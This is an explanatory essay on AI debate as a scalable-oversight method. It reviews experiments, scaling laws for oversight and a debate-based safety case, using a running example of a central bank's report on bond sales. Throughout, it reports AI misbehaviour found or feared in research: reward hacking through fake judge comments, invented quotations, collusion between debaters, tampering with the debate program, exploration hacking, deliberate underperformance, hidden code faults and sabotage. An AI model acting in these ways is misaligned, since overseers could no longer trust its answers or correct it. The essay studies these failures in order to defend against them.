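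When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports better results with GPT-4-Turbo, a later model. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, and model judges reached 76%. More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Letting human judges ask questions made no difference.

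The human judges also had a fair idea of when they were right. Discarding every verdict with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. A developer using debate to check a long report could hold the report back if the judge is unsure. But the result depends on verified quotations, since without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

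In both studies, the debaters were people or models that had not been trained to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself, and tested it on 433 questions. The training did not use the correct answers, but it raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than it had before this training. A model trained as a consultant quoted less and repeated itself more, and its training did not make the judge more accurate.

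| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* | GPT-4-Turbo | models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | not given | 68% | 77% |

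Arnesen and colleagues also tested what debate adds to hearing both sides. They showed the judge arguments from two consultants who defended opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge's accuracy was 75%, only two points lower than with debate. Debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two. So most of the benefit came from comparing two cases, and little from refutation. This is a concern for long answers, where the procedure depends on a challenger attacking a specific passage and an answerer defending it. However, the debater was an 8-billion-parameter model, which may just have been poor at rebuttal.

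### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, they hid an article from the judge. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, they hid nothing, so the judge was at a disadvantage only when it was a weaker model than the debaters.

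Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than with no help, but judges who read the article did better still. When nothing was hidden, debate improved accuracy slightly or not at all compared with no help, and it lowered accuracy when the judge was the same model as the debaters. Part of debate's success on the hidden-article tasks therefore comes from giving the judge information, and a judge with time to read the source should read it. A judge of a hundred-page report often lacks that time, so the hidden-article experiments are more relevant to long answers than they first seem.

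Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study also looked at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. When it argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges caught its mistakes much more often, but they also doubted it somewhat more when it was right. That makes debate the better choice for approving long reports, where a false approval is worse than a false rejection.

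Debate can help human judges even when no information is hidden from them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers 507 human judgments about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers balanced each group so that about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell slightly after a consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is real, but about two judges in five were still wrong, and with roughly 90 judges in that condition, 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss.

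Combining several judges helped more. When groups voted, with each vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other judges added nothing. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Developers who replace human judges with a model should therefore test that model first.

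### Labelling whole solutions

The May 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues comes closer to judging long answers. A strong model writes a complete solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The label could serve as a training reward. The judge sees everything, and neither model has to defend a position it considers false. In the consultancy baseline, the model that wrote the solution argues for it without a critic.

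The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the proportion of solutions given that label that deserved it with the proportion of solutions deserving the label that were given it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

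| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programs | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programs | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programs | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points |
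| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points |

The top two pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability, about nine points, but debate helped only one of them. A better predictor of whether debate helped was having both a critic who recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and a judge who checks the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers can test for both conditions before they use debate.

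In the three successful pairs, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems, so the critic contributed more than extra computation. The size of the gain is less certain, because the 14-point gain on programs shrank to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt.

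### Resolving the disagreement instead

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak judge shouldn't have to choose between two sophisticated arguments. Instead, two models look for the premise or step on which they disagree, examine it together, and may change their answers. The models stop when they agree or after five rounds, and then the judge decides.

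The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Weak judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after reading two independent consultants, and 62.1% after a collaborative discussion. Choosing randomly between the two models' answers would have scored 50%, so debate did not help these judges choose between them.

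The better model of each pair was right on 64.6% of the questions before any discussion, so always trusting that model would have been more accurate than collaboration or any other method tested. The judges had little influence, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judges almost always accepted the agreed answer. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges, debate led by about three to four points.

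The study assumes that the models are trying to find the truth, but debate is meant to work without that assumption. Even with cooperative models, more than a third of the discussions led to a wrong verdict, nearly always because both models had settled on the same wrong answer. If two models agree on a false account of past bond sales, the judge has no sign that anything is wrong. For a long report, collaboration might still be a useful first step to clear up misunderstandings, provided the challenger is still rewarded for any objection it maintains.

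### How large the gap in ability can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight degrades as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. An overseer rated $E_G$ beats an opponent rated $E_H$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

The researchers gave each model a general ability rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and a separate rating for each side of four oversight games. In the debate game, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. The other games were the party game Mafia, hiding a malicious function in a program, and a simulated escape from an AI company. The researchers then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game.

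The researchers then calculated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseer starts 400 points below its target in general ability. In the chatbot ranking, a gap that size means users prefer the stronger model's replies about ten times out of eleven. The calculation allows intermediate steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and the researchers chose the number of steps that gives the highest overall chance of success. That chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden code and 9.4% for the simulated escape.

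So 51.7% is an estimate from fitted lines, not the share of debates that judges got right. How good it is also depends on the number of steps. For a single choice between two answers, it would be barely better than guessing, but a process with two steps that each succeed 72% of the time would also succeed about 52% of the time. Either way, it is far too low for a report that could set off a financial crisis.

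The trends in performance as models become more capable are more encouraging. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judges. Two other datasets gave similar results, but on a fourth neither judges nor debaters improved much with capability. Engels and colleagues assume that the debaters really compete, and warn that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

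### Critics of code and proofs

The closest tests on longer outputs are studies of models that look for faults in other models' work. Elasky and colleagues summarise earlier studies, which found that written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and in model-written code, but that critics also report problems that don't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. Using stronger models therefore doesn't guarantee that the challenger will expose more faults, because the answerer improves too.

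The hidden-code game measures something similar. One model alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but fails on an input the model has chosen, and another model audits the program. Even the strongest attackers succeeded only slightly more than half the time against the weakest auditors. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid the change better. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were often obvious to a person, so the game provides little evidence about answerers who are good at hiding faults.

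In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Mathematicians graded a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The critic listed the problems it found in a proof and then predicted the grade. If the true grade was $s$ and it predicted $s'$, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, as long as it followed the required format.

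Under this reward, a critic that correctly grades a flawed proof as 0 gets full reward even if every flaw it lists is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore used experts' ratings of the first critic's reports to train a second critic, which checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the first critic's reward by the second critic's score. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate. However, the second critic assigned these quality scores, so some of the improvement may reflect the first critic learning to write reports that the second scores highly.

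The same loophole exists in a debate about a long report. A judge who decides only whether the report is good or bad will reward a challenger for rejecting a bad report, even if the challenger's objection is invented. The debate avoids this if the verdict depends on the specific objection and the answerer can contest that objection. Shao and colleagues also found that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Huang and colleagues' specialists found much the same with research reports.

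In the last two rounds of training, the system graded new proofs without people. It criticised each proof many times, had other checks confirm or reject each reported flaw, and gave full marks only if no flaw was confirmed. In spot checks, its grades agreed well with those of experts. For the hardest competition problems, the model revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition.

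Repeated checks work well against flaws that each check has a fair chance of finding. If each check has a 5% chance of finding a flaw and the checks are independent, the flaw survives all 64 about 4% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it survives about half the time, and a flaw that the critic cannot recognise always survives. The method also suits proofs better than reports, because a proof contains everything needed to check it, while rereading a report will not reveal that it leaves out a market panic.

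### A direct test

None of these experiments combines a long answer, a challenger who has to search it and a judge who sees only fragments. A direct test could. It would start with 40,000-word reports that specialists have checked, and plant at most one fault in each copy:

| Planted fault | How to make it | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| False central claim | Overstate the pace of past bond sales on page 64 | Reject |
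| Bad inference | Keep every fact true but recommend a pace they don't support | Reject |
| Omission | Remove the episode in which a fast sale caused a panic | Reject |
| Slanted selection | Replace fifty middling estimates with the most optimistic defensible ones | Reject |
| Harmless slip | Change a year that has no bearing on the advice | Approve |
| None | Leave the report as it is | Approve |

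The experimenters would save each report before the debate and let the debaters quote only from the saved copy. They would not tell the challenger whether its report contained a fault. Different groups of judges would see at most 20, 200 or 2,000 words of the report (0.05%, 0.5% or 5%) and have ten minutes to decide.

Three more groups would show whether the debate was worth the extra effort. The first would get the whole report and the same ten minutes, but no help. The second would hear only from the answerer. The third would read a single objection without a reply, because Elasky and colleagues got nearly all of debate's benefit that way.

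Instead of overall accuracy, experimenters should report both the share of seriously faulty reports that judges approve (missed faults) and the share of acceptable reports they reject (false alarms). Both numbers are needed because a judge could avoid missing any faults by rejecting every report, or avoid false alarms by approving every report. Experimenters should also list missed faults separately for each kind of fault, since a method that catches every false number but no omissions would look respectable on average.

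The test needn't be very large. If judges approve none of 59 reports with a given fault, the experimenters can be 95% confident that the true rate of missed faults is below 5%, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Each row of the table would need 59 debates, making 354 debates, or 59 hours of judging, for each limit on reveals. If judges missed 8 of 59 faults, the measured rate would be 14%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 25%. These figures assume independent debates, so the experimenters would need more debates if they reused a few reports many times.

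The procedure can miss a fault because the challenger didn't find it or because the judge didn't believe the challenger. To separate these causes, experimenters could tell some challengers where the fault is. If judges uphold 90% of these challengers' objections but catch only half the faults when challengers have to search, the procedure needs better challengers, and better rules for judges would help little.

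Checking the original reports would take the most time, up to an hour per statement. It would be faster to invent an economy, with a program generating the accounts and price histories of a fictional central bank and a model writing the report from them. The experimenters would then know the truth of every figure. As with the science-fiction stories, the judge couldn't rely on prior knowledge, and the debaters could use the generated accounts as outside evidence. Real reports would still be necessary to test forecasts and disputed causes.

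Faults planted in a finished report are probably easier to find than faults the answerer includes deliberately, because the rest of the report was written without the planted faults and may contradict them. A harder test would reward the answerer for writing the whole report around a fault of its own choosing, with a bonus if the judge approves the report. Barnes and colleagues planned similar tests for any rules that seemed to work, using harder questions, outside attackers and a bounty for making the rules fail.

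## Training on the verdicts and releasing the answer

A verdict settles a dispute about one report, but Irving and colleagues wanted debate to make a system's answers honest in advance rather than to check each answer before use.

### From verdicts to rewards

One model usually plays both debaters, writing reports as the answerer and attacking them as the challenger. After each debate, the training program makes the winner's choices slightly more likely and the loser's slightly less likely. This is *self-play*, the method that produced AlphaZero. Each debater always faces an opponent near its own level. At first the challenger only has to beat a clumsy answerer, but as the reports improve, its objections have to improve too.

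People can't judge debates fast enough to supply every verdict that training needs. If training took 100,000 debates and a person needed ten minutes to judge each one, the work would take about 16,700 hours, or eight years full-time. Irving and colleagues therefore propose having people judge a sample of the debates and training a second model to predict their verdicts. They expect this judge model to need less ability than the debaters, and so less data, because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers can test the judge model by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates. They would have to keep testing, because the debaters keep changing and may find arguments that fool the model but not the person.

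When the answerer in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment was trained without a challenger, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as *reward hacking*. It learned to add comments to its solutions that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

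With a critic in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they were at the start. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then stayed near the peak instead of collapsing. This stability matters more for policy reports, which have no answer key to show when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

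When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. A program that checks quotations against a saved copy of the report would stop this particular trick.

The evidence is mixed on whether the challenger has to learn alongside the answerer. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a challenger that stayed fixed did no better than having no challenger, but they also cite another team that found little benefit from optimising it. Training the challenger probably matters more for long reports, where it has to find the flaw as well as explain it.

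### Releasing the report without a debate

After training, Irving and colleagues' procedure stops as soon as the model has stated its answer, so nobody challenges or judges it. A central bank that asks for the report on quantitative easing receives a hundred pages without a verdict. The commitments, reveals and objections all happened in earlier debates about other reports, so the bank relies on the model still writing as if a challenger were about to read every page.

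The developer pays for debates only during training, so each later answer costs no more than any other model's. Irving and colleagues add that a model could still debate itself to strengthen an answer. But in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the answers to new problems were still wrong after debate training, and a released answer comes with no indication of whether it is wrong. Newer models would get more of those problems right, but a policy report is harder to get right than a problem with a single numerical answer.

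Kenton and colleagues found that learning to persuade the judge transferred to new problems better than learning to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge has the same weaknesses whatever the question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model that has learned a few persuasive tricks will probably use them in the report for the central bank too.

An alternative is to hold a debate on each important answer before releasing it. Ten minutes of a judge's time is little to spend when a central bank is about to sell bonds worth billions. The check could be even shorter, since Elasky and colleagues got most of debate's benefit from a single objection.

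Buhl and colleagues propose something stricter for research papers written by AI systems. They would train a separate version of the model as a checker, hold several debates on each paper, and use the paper only if it passes all of them. Suppose one debate passes 10% of bad papers and 95% of good ones. If the debates were independent, five of them would pass one bad paper in 100,000 and 77% of the good ones. In practice they won't be independent. A judge who didn't understand the objection to page 64 the first time probably won't understand it the fifth time, so it would help to change the judge and the challenger between debates.

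Each verdict also needs to be more reliable when a debate is used to check an answer before release than when it is used for training. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random mistakes to average out over training, leaving only systematic ones to worry about, but this can't happen with a single verdict on a single report. Training may also lead the challenger to object to every report, in which case the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that it objected. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

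### Debaters of equal strength who don't cooperate

If the answerer is much stronger than the challenger, it can tell lies that the challenger can't refute. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model for both, which equalizes their abilities but not the difficulty of their roles. Hiding one false sentence among 2,048 may be much easier than finding it, though in Kenton and colleagues' experiment the imbalance favoured the critic. Arnesen and colleagues expect better debaters to produce better verdicts as long as skill at refuting grows along with skill at arguing, but self-play doesn't guarantee that it will.

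Developers can easily notice a lopsided win rate and correct it with word limits, an extra round or more computing time for the weaker role. An even win rate is less informative, because two debaters who both ignore the truth can also split their wins. To tell the difference, developers would have to plant faults in some reports and count how many the challenger finds.

Irving and colleagues also suggest showing each debater the other's activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it writes. A debater could then easily discover a deliberate lie, but might still find it hard to refute. This wouldn't help if the answerer sincerely believed the sentence on page 64.

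Equal debaters don't help if they agree not to expose each other's lies. The main protection is that one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but since nobody can define honesty in advance, the two could tell matching lies and both be rewarded. They also warn that a capable debater might break into the program that runs the debate and change the game so that both sides always win. The opponent could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, provided it prefers that to winning every later debate.

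Opposed rewards also give little protection if a model has aims beyond its reward, since two copies might each give up some reward to protect an aim they share. Buhl and colleagues raise the same worry about the judge model, which might deliberately misrepresent what people would say. A developer could test for cooperation by planting a false sentence in an answer and asking the model about it outside any debate. If the model finds the sentence when asked but never mentions it as challenger, inability doesn't explain its silence. The developer could also occasionally run debates against another company's model as a further check.

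### Judges who already believe the lie

Suppose the judge has always thought that bond markets can absorb any volume of sales. The false sentence on page 64 then sounds right, and the challenger may have to argue from premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Psychologists call this *belief bias*, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's beliefs rather than by its logic. Irving and colleagues think the PSPACE theorem suggests a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can settle, but they don't know whether people are above it.

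When judges choose between two answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that people reached 57.6% accuracy. At that accuracy, a majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 94% of the time. If each judge were right only 45% of the time, the majority would be right about 16% of the time. Voting therefore helps when judges are wrong for different reasons, but does harm when most of them share one false belief.

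Irving and colleagues also suggest that developers give more weight to people who judge well, whom they might identify with tests of open-mindedness. Developers could change the instructions, since people score higher on science tests when the questions ask what is known rather than what they believe. They could also train judges or avoid questions that people judge badly. Setting aside hesitant verdicts helps somewhat. In the same study of human judges, accuracy rose from 61.3% for all verdicts to 74.0% for those given with at least 75% confidence. Raising the threshold to 85% added only one more percentage point and discarded nearly three quarters of the verdicts.

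Panels of models are a weaker remedy than they look. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of repeated judgments by one model are correlated, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for stronger models from MiniMax. With pairwise correlation $r$, an average over $n$ judges is worth

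$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. At $r=0.7$, seven judges are worth about 1.3, and no number of them is worth 1.5. Mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent either.

Debate can strengthen a model's false belief. The study of human judges also gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true or a false belief about each topic. In panels of three, reading the debate raised the accuracy of copies with the true belief from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered that of copies with the false belief from 10.9% to 3.9%. This may be partly because the instructions asked the model to answer from the assigned point of view. But among copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief, debate raised accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. A developer can run the same kind of test on a judge before training starts.

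### Reaching honesty and staying there

Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it, or may find it and lose it again. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and learn to point out flaws along the way.
2. Because nobody lies any more, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them starts lying again, and wins for a while.

For long reports this seems quite likely. If every report is sound, the challenger wins nothing by searching page 64 for a false figure, and training may shift its effort to quibbles about wording. One remedy is to save copies of the debaters from earlier in training and have the current ones debate them. The first version of AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, used such a pool of opponents, but later versions did not. Planting faults in some reports would also keep the challenger practiced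 at finding them.

Kenton and colleagues looked for cycles by matching answerers with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The answerers kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critics until about 25%. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycling. But they only compared stages about 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

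No real system will play perfectly, so we need to know how debaters behave close to the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters there will sometimes miss arguments but not mislead on purpose, and admit that this hope is far from a solid argument. The evidence so far is mixed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, where the challenger assigns probabilities to the parts of a claim. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. Kenton and colleagues mention another team's debate training on mathematics, in which the answers became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

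### Strategies that nobody tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does. If the challenger raises the right objection to a missing market panic only once in 10,000 attempts, training may end before any verdict has rewarded it. The debaters then appear to have reached an equilibrium because neither has found a better strategy.

A model might also deliberately avoid exposing a certain kind of lie during training, so that no verdict reinforces the skill. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect it. One is to keep the answerer fixed and continue training the challenger. If the answerer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that training hadn't missed much, although a challenger that holds back on purpose could continue to do so. Another is to let a trusted model make many attempts at the same debate and see whether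 its best attempt earns more reward than the trained model does. They say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, and they expect a solution to need new methods for looking inside models.

Experiments with models that researchers made to underperform give some idea of the difficulty. Kenton and colleagues told the answerer to give wrong answers, but training made it about as accurate as an answerer with normal instructions. They call this a mild test. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that deliberate underperformance faded more slowly when judges were weaker or debates were longer, which is a concern for hundred-page reports that need many rounds.

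### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues tried to work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Their paper sketches a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. Developers send a question to a sealed data centre, the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked data or false conclusions. The argument has four claims:

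1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim links debate to honesty. Developers can't check the system's papers against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare them with an imaginary procedure that nobody could run in practice. It would involve writing out every argument and counterargument and asking a judge about every branch. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure, and that the procedure nearly always finds the truth. Obfuscated arguments could make debate's results differ from the procedure's, which is why the sketch needs stable decompositions. The procedure could also miss the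 truth if judges make systematic errors, or if experts know something only from long experience and can't defend it step by step.

In the sketch, unlike in the 2018 proposal, debate continues after training ends. Every answer and action of the deployed system still goes to a debate, and the developer retrains the system at regular intervals. If the system starts to behave differently on new kinds of questions, debates will catch some of the errors and retraining will correct them. This works only if the developer can tolerate the errors made in the meantime.

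That condition can be made precise. Let $c$ be the most damage one decision can do, $k$ the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and $\varepsilon'$ the error rate that remains after training. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss over $T$ decisions is at most of the order of

$$ck\sqrt{T}+c\,\varepsilon' T.$$

Dividing by $T$ gives the loss per decision. The first part, from delays in retraining, shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate. The second stays at $c\,\varepsilon'$ however long the system runs, which is tolerable if $c$ is a wasted afternoon but not reassuring if $c$ is a financial crisis.

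For the fourth claim, the developer estimates how many bad actions sabotage would take and shows that the agent can't get away with that many. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per question with an error rate of 1%, or ten bad actions on average. The agent could keep to that average and still commit sabotage by behaving perfectly in four runs out of five and taking 50 bad actions in the fifth. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs, though Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one system might coordinate without exchanging messages.

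They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. It fails in high-stakes settings because retraining comes too late and even a few errors are too many. They suggest debating several candidate actions before carrying any out. They also think people plausibly make fewer mistakes about the most severe harms, in which case the errors that debate misses would mostly be minor.

### One crisis or a hundred weak reports

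Suppose a model writes 10,000 policy reports a year and 1% of them give poor advice. The safety case covers this kind of use if each of those 100 reports makes somebody's decision only slightly worse, because the developer can find the pattern through debates and retrain the model.

A central bank would act on this report only once, and if the advice based on page 64 caused a crisis, retraining the model afterwards wouldn't undo it. The 1% error rate is also weak evidence about this report, because a model with harmful goals would make its rare errors where they did the most damage. The report needs its own debate before release, with several judges and access to the banks' published holdings.

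The central bank can also reduce the stakes by selling at a fraction of the recommended pace for a few months, watching how the market responds, and only then speeding up. This turns one large decision into a series of smaller ones, each of which it can stop. Acting gradually wouldn't work for a leaked password, or for a contract that binds both sides as soon as they sign it.

### The assumptions at each step

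| Step | Assumption | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the answer | The text can't change | Strong: stored files and hash trees work; commitment raised honest wins from 59.7% to 85.2% in Irving and colleagues' four-pixel game |
| Fixing the answer | The meaning can't change | Weak: cross-examination has a theory but little testing |
| Challenging a passage | A few fragments are enough | Fair: a proof for ideal debaters; 84% accuracy after judges saw 3.5% of a story |
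| Finding the flaw | The challenger can find it, or the argument is stable | Proofs under strict conditions; nobody knows how many real questions meet them |
| Deciding | Judges can tell serious flaws from trivial ones | Very little for long reports |
| Warning of harm | A short warning is both safe and convincing | No direct test; proofs show that some secrets can't stay hidden |
| Judging | Judges are good enough despite belief bias | Mixed: 57.6% for people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 88% when debaters could quote a hidden story |
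| Training | Debaters are evenly matched | Fair: shared models help, but Kenton and colleagues also needed word limits |
| Training | Debaters don't collude | Opposed rewards discourage it; little testing |
| Training | Play settles near honesty | One encouraging experiment in mathematics; mixed results elsewhere |
| Training | Debaters try the best strategies | Weak: Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable guarantee |
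| Release | Honesty carries over to answers nobody debates | Weak: a gain of two percentage points on new mathematics problems |
| Release | Single errors are tolerable | Depends on the use: plausible for routine reports, false for the bond sale |
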